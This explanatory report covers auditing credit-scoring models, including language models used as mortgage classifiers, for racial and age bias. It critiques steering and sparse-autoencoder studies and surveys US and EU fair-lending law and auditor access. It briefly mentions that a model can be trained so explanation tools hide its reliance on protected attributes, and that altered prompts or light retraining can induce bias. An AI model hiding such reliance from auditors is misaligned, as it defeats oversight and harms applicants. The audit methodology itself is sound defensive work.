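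The guarantee covers only the applicants used in the repair. Across the full datasets, unfairness fell by an average of 96%, compared with 71% for the best rival method. Like a flip test, the basic form of ProF varies only the protected inputs, so it does not help with proxies.

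## Equal approvals and different internal states in language models

A lender can also use a language model as a credit classifier by writing the application out as text and asking for a decision, though this is still unusual. Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025), in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk*, reviewed 60 papers. In many of them, the language model extracts information from analyst reports or news, sometimes for a separate decision-tree model to process. But a language model that makes the credit decision itself is a hard test for an internal audit, because it has billions of weights and can read the applicant's name.

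In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England audited both the outputs and the internal states of such models. The main model they tested, Google's Gemma-3-12B, approved almost the same share of mortgage applications from people with typically black and typically white names, although its internal states differed between the two groups. They conclude that the model still contains a racial bias but suppresses it. The equal approvals are well established for the applications they tested, but the claim of hidden bias depends on how one interprets an experiment that greatly amplified the internal difference.

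### The paired applications

Tripathy and Buckmann invented 1,500 pairs of applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score band, income, loan size, loan-to-value ratio and county, and differed only in the name, which came from a list of 15 typically black names or 15 typically white ones. The software restricted the model's reply to A for approve or B for deny. The decision was the letter with the higher score, and the margin was A's score minus B's.

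Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with black names. In 12 pairs it approved only the application with the white name, and in 10 it approved only the one with the black name. McNemar's test, which compares those two counts, gave a p-value of 0.83. The average margins for the two groups were also about the same at each level of credit score. Approvals rose with credit score, so the model was using the financial data.

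In this flip test, changing the name changed the decision in 1.5% of pairs. Those changes may have nothing to do with race, since replacing one white name with another might flip just as many decisions. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the approval gap of about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so these names are very unlikely to have a large average effect.

### Other prompts give other results

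Equal treatment of names doesn't guarantee equal treatment of other signs of race. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four language models two versions of each of 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied. One version described the actual neighbourhood, which had many black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The other described a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The prompt stated the minority share of the population outright.

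Three of the four models denied the same applications more often when they came from minority neighbourhoods. The largest gap was in Llama-3.1-8B, which denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of the same applications when they came from white ones. Tripathy and Buckmann tested the same version of Llama and found no gap between black and white names.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost equal denial rates. But when it denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood version. An auditor can find that difference by reading the model's reasons as well as its decisions, without examining its internal states.

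*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that commercial models also recommended more denials and higher interest rates for black applicants, whether the prompt stated race or only implied it through a name. Telling the study's baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. The anti-bias instructions that Agarwal and colleagues tried were less reliable and sometimes widened the gap. Gemma's equal approvals were measured with one kind of cue in one short prompt, and may therefore not hold for other cues or prompts.

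### The mean difference vector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it has a state, which is a long list of activations, and every layer adds to the values in that list. Tripathy and Buckmann recorded Gemma's state after each of its 48 layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

For each pair, they subtracted the state for the white name from the state for the black name, then averaged the differences over all 1,500 pairs. For example, if there were only two pairs and each state had two numbers, differences of (1, 0) and (1, 2) would give a mean difference vector of (1, 1). Its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, would be about 1.4.

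In Gemma, the length grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the growth as the model amplifying a signal about race and the final drop as a safeguard that suppresses it.

Neither interpretation is secure, because the state also changes size. The difference vector was about 1% of the state's size at layer 24, where the vector began to grow, and still about 1% at layer 46, where the vector was longest, so it grew about as fast as the state between those layers.

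The final drop, from 1,200 to 8, has a similar problem. Gemma rescales its state after the last layer, and the Hugging Face software the researchers used normally records the last state after that rescaling. If they used this recorded value, much of the drop is just a change of scale. They also found that the paired states pointed in slightly less similar directions in the last layer than before, which is odd if the model was removing the difference there.

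In hiring, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also found internal differences between demographic groups without significant differences in hiring rates. It concludes that behavioural tests often underestimate the distinctions inside a model. That is true of the distinctions a model encodes, but encoding a distinction doesn't prove that the model uses it.

### Adding the vector to the state

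To test for use, Tripathy and Buckmann turned to steering, which means adding a vector to the state while the model runs:

new state = old state + multiplier × mean difference vector

A positive multiplier moves the state towards the average for black names, and a negative one moves it towards the average for white names. The experiment used multipliers of 5, 10, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 in every second layer, on 100 randomly chosen pairs. Gemma had approved 32 of the white-name applications and 31 of the black-name ones.

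| Applications | Moved towards | Change looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Black names | Denial | Nearly all changed, in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black name, approved | White names | Denial | Little effect |
| White name, denied | Black names | Approval | Little effect |
| Black name, denied | White names | Approval | Little effect |

The nearly complete reversal needed a multiplier of 40. Steering in the early and late layers did little.

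An ordinary two-way effect would produce most of the pattern that Tripathy and Buckmann describe as an asymmetric bias. If moving towards black names lowers the margin and moving towards white names raises it, then the decisions in the second and third rows can't change, because the push only reinforces them. Only the last row doesn't fit, because the push towards white names should have produced some approvals there.

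Even that may simply reflect how far the margins were from zero before the push. Suppose the approved applications have margins of about 1 and the denied ones about −5. A push that changes every margin by 3 in the expected direction would flip all the approvals but none of the denials. The model denied nearly three-quarters of applications, many of them with very low credit scores, so margins like these are plausible. Reporting the average change in margin for each row would show whether this explanation is right, which a count of flipped decisions can't do.

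### How strong the push was

The vector is about 1% as large as the model's internal state, so multiplying it by 40 produces a change about 40% as large as the state. Even the smallest multiplier Tripathy and Buckmann tested, 5, makes the vector five times its natural size. They did not test a multiplier of 1, which would give an application with a white name roughly the internal state it would have had with a black name.

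The original flip test is close to that missing experiment, because changing the name produces the internal difference at its natural size in every layer. The change altered 22 of 1,500 decisions and did not clearly favour either group. The paired applications therefore show that information along this direction has little effect in normal use, while the steering result shows what it can do when amplified.

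The two results are easy to reconcile. Suppose the full push lowers an applicant's margin by 4, and the effect is proportional to the multiplier. At natural size, the margin would fall by 0.1, which would change the decision only for applicants just above the cutoff. The effect isn't proportional in language models, so at natural size it could be even smaller than this, or somewhat larger.

A push of 40% is strong, though not unheard of. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a steering study of moral reasoning, used pushes of 9% to 14% and checked that most of the steered activations stayed within their normal range. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered 17 models towards concepts such as Paris. The effect rose with steering strength at first, then declined as stronger steering degraded the model's output.

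That degradation is easy to overlook in a forced choice, because a model that would otherwise produce nonsense still has to answer A or B, and the software records the answer as a decision. An auditor should therefore also report the total probability the model gave to A and B before the software blocked the alternatives.

### The control vectors

An arbitrary vector of the same length might also turn approvals into denials, so the experiment needs one as a control. Tripathy and Buckmann built their placebo vectors from pairs in which both names came from the same racial group. These vectors flipped far fewer approvals, but they were also much shorter, even relative to the state, and were scaled by the same multipliers. They would therefore probably have flipped fewer approvals whatever their direction.

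The vector's shortness is informative. Averaging over many pairs cancels most differences between individual names, so a long vector would mean that the black and white lists differ systematically. Race is the obvious explanation for such a difference, but not the only one. Comparing a list of common names with a list of rare names would also produce a systematic difference, even if every name were typically white.

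The only control of equal length was the original vector with its sign reversed. It left most approvals of applications with black names unchanged, which is fair evidence that large interventions don't automatically cause denials. But it is only one of thousands of possible directions, and the researchers tested it on different applications than the original vector.

They don't report testing random vectors of the same length. Wu and colleagues treat it as a basic requirement that a steering effect appear with the chosen direction, reverse with a contrasting one, and not appear with random directions. An auditor could run the missing test with little compute on the same 32 approvals, using perhaps 100 random vectors at each multiplier. The auditor should also test the same-race vectors after rescaling them to the length of the race vector.

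### Moving a late vector to an earlier layer

The vector was longest in the late layers, where adding it changed few decisions. To test whether those layers held information about race or just accumulated noise, Tripathy and Buckmann took the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added them at layer 24, which was sensitive to steering. With a multiplier of only 10, the vector from layer 46 turned all 32 approvals into denials. At some settings, the late vectors flipped more decisions than layer 24's own vector. The researchers took this as evidence that the model keeps strengthening the signal while learning not to use it.

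However, they don't report adjusting the vectors to the same length. Suppose the state at layer 46 is four times as long as the state at layer 24, and each layer's vector is 1% as long as its state. The layer 46 vector is then 4% as long as the layer 24 state, so adding it there with a multiplier of 10 gives a push of 40%. Layer 24's own vector needs a multiplier of 40 to give the same push. In this example, length alone would explain why the late vector needed a smaller multiplier.

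*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) cautions that equal multipliers are not comparable across layers because the typical size of the state changes with depth. Wu and colleagues found the same problem between models. With fixed multipliers, larger models seemed easier to steer, but the trend disappeared when they set the push as a fraction of the state's size.

The late vector may also work at layer 24 because it contains much of layer 24's own vector. Each layer adds to the state without erasing it, so an early difference usually persists. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the late difference isn't all noise, but it doesn't show that the later layers made the signal stronger.

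### Looking for a race feature

Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders to rewrite the activations as features. Their autoencoders had about 16,000 features each and covered layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. They tested whether each feature's activation differed between black and white names after adjusting for credit score, income and the other details. The features with the largest differences had no recognisable connection to race.

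The researchers suggest that the information is spread over many features, or that the autoencoders were too small. The autoencoders may also have lost the information, since they reproduce the state only approximately and a difference of about 1% could easily disappear in the error.

The size of the autoencoder probably doesn't fully explain the result. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found a race feature with autoencoders of the same width in two older Gemma models reading hospital notes. The feature alone predicted whether a patient was black with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. It was also active on words about cocaine and imprisonment.

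Artificially amplifying this feature made the two models judge more patients likely to become belligerent, raising the share by 51 and 80 percentage points. Amplifying the corresponding feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points.

Ahsan and Wallace took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the note, so a single revealing word was enough for a feature to register. But the mortgage vectors came from the last token, after the model had combined the name with the rest of the text. If Tripathy and Buckmann also applied their autoencoders to that token, they could have missed a feature that was active on the name itself.

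Identifying what a feature represents is also harder than finding it. Ahsan and Wallace looked up the published labels for their features and found that one described as vehicle maintenance responded to heart-valve replacements in hospital notes. A credit auditor should check what a feature responds to in loan applications before ruling it out based on its label.

### Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1

Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the work on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both models treated the two groups of names equally, and the difference vector grew through the layers in both, but the steering results didn't match.

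In Qwen2.5 the sensitive layers came later than in Gemma, and decisions on applications with black names flipped most readily, the opposite of Gemma. If a shared stereotype from the training text were responsible, the difference between names would probably run in the same direction in both models. The direction may instead reflect how each model's margins were distributed, or how each model responds to a large disturbance.

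Steering produced no reliable change in Llama-3.1. At the layers where it had any effect, the combined probability of A and B fell below one half, so the model was no longer following the instruction to answer with one of those letters. The researchers attribute this to the model's smaller size and warn against treating it as a sign of robustness.

### Whether suppressed information makes a model fragile

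Nobody multiplies the vector by 40 in normal use, but Tripathy and Buckmann argue that a model that suppresses information about race, instead of lacking it, can start using it again when conditions change. In separate attack experiments, they found that altered instructions and light retraining could each produce lower approval rates for black names.

This is a legitimate concern for a lender that plans to change its prompts or retrain its model. But the experiments don't show that the internal difference caused the weakness. The name is in the application, so any model could learn to use it, even one with no earlier association between race and credit. A better test would remove the internal difference from one copy of the model and check whether that copy is harder to attack than the original.

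It is also unclear whether training suppressed anything. The version of Gemma without instruction training approved every application, so it can't serve as a comparison. In hiring, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found small demographic effects in models before such training and much larger ones afterwards, in favour of women and black candidates and against disabled candidates.

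### Removing the difference instead of amplifying it

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used difference vectors in the opposite way, to neutralise race and gender in models that screen job applicants. In simple prompts with an anti-bias instruction, four open models treated matched candidates almost equally. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, the models favoured black candidates over white ones by up to 11 percentage points and, usually by a smaller margin, women over men.

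The researchers used a different, artificial dataset to compute the directions that separate the groups. They then fixed every application's position along those directions at the midpoint between the groups. For example, if the average position on the race direction is 6 for white candidates and 2 for black candidates, the edit sets every candidate's position to 4 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. They applied the edit at every token in every layer.

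The gaps fell to less than 2.5 percentage points in every case and usually below 1. This result is better evidence of reliance than the mortgage experiment, because the edit removes information at its natural strength and the decisions change. The edit also reduced gaps that arose when a candidate's college was the only clue to race, although the directions came from other cues. In the settings without bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by no more than 1.8%, so it didn't close the gaps by accepting or rejecting everyone.

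Gemma-3-12B, the model in the mortgage study, was one of the four. The edit closed its gap too, but its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 73.2% to 69.5%, the largest loss of the four. An earlier version of the edit set the position to zero instead of the midpoint and left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that these models' unusually large activations make them sensitive to such changes, which is another reason to be careful with a push of 40%.

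The same edit would be useful in the mortgage study. There is no average gap to close, but the edit could show whether the 22 changed decisions depended on race. If such changes became much rarer after the edit but stayed about as common after a random edit of the same size, the model was probably using racial information for a few applicants near the cutoff.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* reduced racial gaps in lending by adding a small multiple of a race vector. Mistral's average difference in interest rates between otherwise identical black and white applicants fell from 14 to 3.9 hundredths of a percentage point, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 6.5 to 6.1. The researchers tried 21 multipliers for each model and kept the one that gave the smallest gap on the simulated applications. Some of the improvement may therefore be luck, and a lender would need to measure the gap again on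 new applicants.

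## Law, access and data for an internal audit

An auditor who has shown that a classifier uses age or race still needs to know whether the law forbids that use. Discrimination law recognises two main kinds of claim. A disparate-treatment claim alleges that the lender treated someone differently because of a protected attribute, so it calls for evidence that the classifier relied on that attribute. A disparate-impact claim starts from a disparity, alleging that a neutral practice harmed one group more than another without adequate justification.

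### The federal rule in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 originally banned credit discrimination based on sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B, which for nearly 50 years recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". A lender could break the old rule unintentionally if a neutral practice fell more heavily on a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not reasonably meet as well.

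The CFPB proposed to drop this test in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, mostly opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged on 22 April 2026. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

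The CFPB's main argument rests on ECOA's wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, largely because that law forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase that refers to effects. ECOA has no such phrase and only forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. Opponents replied that the Supreme Court had used those same words in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that a 1976 Senate report left courts free to consider effects. The CFPB considers a committee report too weak to outweigh the text.

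The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have held that it does, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two judgments on other grounds. Courts make the final decision on what a statute means, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether they will agree with the CFPB.

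They may soon have to decide, because the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

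### Where disparity still matters

Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, and the 2015 decision still stands. State law matters for every kind of loan. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules of their own.

A national lender still has good reason to measure disparities, although enforcement is contested. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. In September, 14 state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The same month, mortgage lenders sued to halt New Jersey's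 disparate-impact rules, which had been in effect since late 2025 (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

### Proxies that nobody chose

Many opponents told the CFPB that disparate impact was especially important for AI credit models, because intent is hard to prove. The CFPB answered that proxies and pretexts for discrimination remain unlawful, and that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that expand access to credit.

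Suppose a network trained without race develops a hidden unit that nobody at the lender designed. The unit combines ZIP code with type of employer, tracks race closely and lowers some applicants' scores. In a disparate-impact case, an internal audit could help identify the cause of an approval gap and test whether a model without the unit predicts repayment equally well. Under the amended federal rule, which makes reliance on a proxy unlawful only when it is intentional, the same audit would show the reliance but not the intent.

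If the lender keeps the unit after reading the audit, a court might have to decide whether it is now applying the proxy intentionally. A lender can know about an effect without wanting it, so its emails and design documents could matter more than any measurement of the network.

### Why using age can be lawful

Regulation B bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, with narrow exceptions. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, however, a scoring system may use age as a predictive variable if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound" and does not count age against anyone aged 62 or older. In a points system, these applicants must get at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group.

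Marta's network would probably meet the age condition if her lender were American. The network relies on age, since it refuses her at 30 and approves her at 50. But if only her age changes, her margin never falls as she gets older (it is 0.9 at 50 and would be 1.65 at 65), so the network treats the oldest applicants at least as well as everyone else. The lender would still have to show that the system is statistically sound, which includes revalidating it periodically. If the input were sex instead of age, the same flip test result would be strong evidence of a violation.

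A points system can also break the rule while favouring older people in general:

| Age | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 30 | 10 |
| 30 to 49 | 20 |
| 50 to 61 | 30 |
| 62 or older | 25 |

The oldest group gets more points than most younger applicants but fewer than those aged 50 to 61, so the system is unlawful. If an auditor numbers the groups from 1 to 4, the correlation between group number and points is 0.83. A test like the one Grau and colleagues used for age would find a strong preference for older applicants and miss the violation. The random forest in *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* showed a similar pattern, rating applicants highest when it treated them as middle-aged.

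A neural network might favour older applicants for small loans and lower their scores for large ones. The CFPB's comments discuss points and scorecards and don't address this case. An auditor can rescore each applicant aged 62 or older at every younger age and report each case in which the younger version scores higher. A lawyer or a court would have to decide how many such cases amount to a "negative factor or value".

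A loan officer who reviews the network's result has less freedom to use age. The officer may use it only to interpret some other fact. For example, a young applicant's short employment record may just mean that she recently started work.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act sets no maximum gap in approval rates between groups and does not require anyone to inspect hidden units.

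Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A lender should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

Equality law defines discrimination and applies regardless of the AI Act's timetable. EU directives on race and sex forbid both direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, in which a neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. An auditor in the EU therefore has to consider both the classifier's reliance on protected attributes and disparities in its outcomes. Protection against age discrimination in lending has come mainly from national law. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, due to apply from 20 November 2026, extends that protection by banning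 discriminatory conditions for consumer credit, though lenders may justify different conditions by objective criteria.

The AI Act also lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. Because of the ban on sharing, an outside auditor may have to send code to the lender and receive only the results.

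"Sensitive" here means the special categories in EU data protection law, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, which do not include age or gender. A lender that audits only for age and gender therefore does not need this exception, though it still needs an ordinary legal basis for processing personal data.

### The Svea Ekonomi case

In March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided a case involving Svea Ekonomi, a credit company that had refused a man credit for an online purchase because of a statistical score based on his gender, age, first language and place of residence. The company had not looked at his income or finances, and he had no record of payment defaults.

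A credit score gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. A man who was refused credit would have got it if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The points reflected differences in payment records between these groups, but a tribunal objected that the statistics described other people's behaviour, not his. It found discrimination, prohibited the practice and backed the prohibition with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

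The scoring method was the decisive evidence. Because the tribunal could read the points, it could compare the man with an otherwise identical woman, which amounts to a flip test. It did not need approval rates or an analysis of hidden units. With a neural network that received gender as an input, changing that input would have allowed the same comparison. If the company had removed gender and the network had reconstructed it from other features, that comparison would have been impossible, and an internal audit would have been more useful.

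### What the auditor needs from the lender

The auditor needs the weights and structure of the network version that makes the decisions, and needs the code that prepares each application just as much. For example, Marta's lender divides her loan of 6,000 euros by a maximum of 10,000, which gives an input of 0.6. An auditor who lacked that code and guessed a maximum of 12,000 would get 0.5. "Bad credit" would then fall to 0.4 and "good credit" would rise to 0.6, so the auditor's copy would approve Marta, whom the lender refused.

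The audit should start by reproducing a sample of past decisions. Any mismatch may come from the data preparation code, the wrong version of the model, or a rule that the lender applies after the network produces its score.

The auditor also needs records of applicants, including those the lender refused. The German Credit data leaves out refused applicants. The sample must include enough members of each group. If 5% of applicants are 62 or older, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 of them, too few to search reliably for exceptions to the age rule.

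Finally, the auditor needs the applicants' protected attributes. Age is usually on file, but race and gender often are not.

### Missing attributes and imputed ones

Regulation B bars American lenders from collecting information on some protected characteristics, with exceptions that include self-tests of compliance. It also requires lenders to collect some of this information for monitoring, notably on mortgages, which is why researchers can test mortgage models for racial gaps much more easily than credit-card models.

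Lenders without data on race often estimate it from surname and address. Supporters of the new rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using such estimates to check their own compliance. The CFPB did not forbid the practice, but it declined to give that confirmation, partly because the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and partly because the agency has no authority over the other laws involved.

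Errors in software's estimates of applicants' race can shrink or enlarge the measured gap in approval rates. Suppose 500 black and 500 white people apply, the lender approves 60% and 80% of them respectively, and the software mislabels one person in five in each group. If the labelling errors are unrelated to approval, the measured rates will be 64% and 76%, which shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to 12.

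| Labels | Approved, labelled black | Approved, labelled white | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 60% | 80% | 20 |
| 20% wrong, unrelated to approval | 64% | 76% | 12 |
| 20% wrong, related to neighbourhood | 56% | 84% | 28 |

In the second row, the errors mix the two groups and hide part of the gap. In the third, the software correctly labels black applicants mainly when they live in mostly black neighbourhoods, where the lender approves 55% of them. It mislabels those who live elsewhere, and the lender approves 80% of these. The lender approves 85% of the white applicants who are labelled correctly and 60% of the rest. The overall approval rates are the same as before, but the measured gap is now too large.

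If the labelling software infers race from ZIP codes, a probe trained on its labels may learn to recognise ZIP codes instead. A hidden unit that responds to neighbourhood will then look like a race unit, even if it cannot distinguish black and white applicants who live on the same street. The auditor should ask a random sample of applicants to state their race voluntarily, use the answers to measure how often the software is wrong in each group, and repeat the main tests on that sample.

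Acting on the audit's results carries legal risk in the United States. The CFPB argues that disparate-impact liability can pressure lenders to balance outcomes by race, which it considers constitutionally suspect. A lender that uses race to retrain its model may therefore face a disparate-treatment claim, so it needs legal advice on both the audit and the retraining.

### Access to the model and the lender's objections

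An auditor with query access can submit applications and see the results, which is enough to run flip tests and measure disparities. The results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that a regulator who wants to know only the size of a gap between groups has little reason to demand the model's weights.

The argument for giving auditors more than query access is that queries answer some questions badly. An auditor without the weights can't freeze a unit, remove a proxy from the activations or check whether two effects cancel. When there are many features, trying every possible application is impractical, but an auditor can use the weights to find combinations worth trying. With the training data and code, the auditor can also retrain the model to find out whether a result is specific to one network or comes from the lender's whole process.

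Lenders object to giving auditors a network's weights because a competitor could copy them and applicants could learn to game the score. Lenders also have to protect customers' records, and a network that has memorised its training loans may reveal details of those loans. These risks justify controlling access rather than refusing it, since the auditor can work on the lender's own computers, under a confidentiality agreement, and take away only aggregate results. A digital fingerprint of the weights file would let a regulator confirm later that the audited model was the one in use.

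When an applicant asks for an explanation of a credit decision and the company claims trade secrets, EU law requires the company to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The ruling concerns applicants' rights and gives auditors no general right of access, but it shows that a claim of secrecy does not automatically prevent outside review.

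A lender can train a model so that explanation tools don't reveal its reliance on a protected attribute. Someone independent of the lender should therefore choose the tests, run them and confirm which model is making the decisions.
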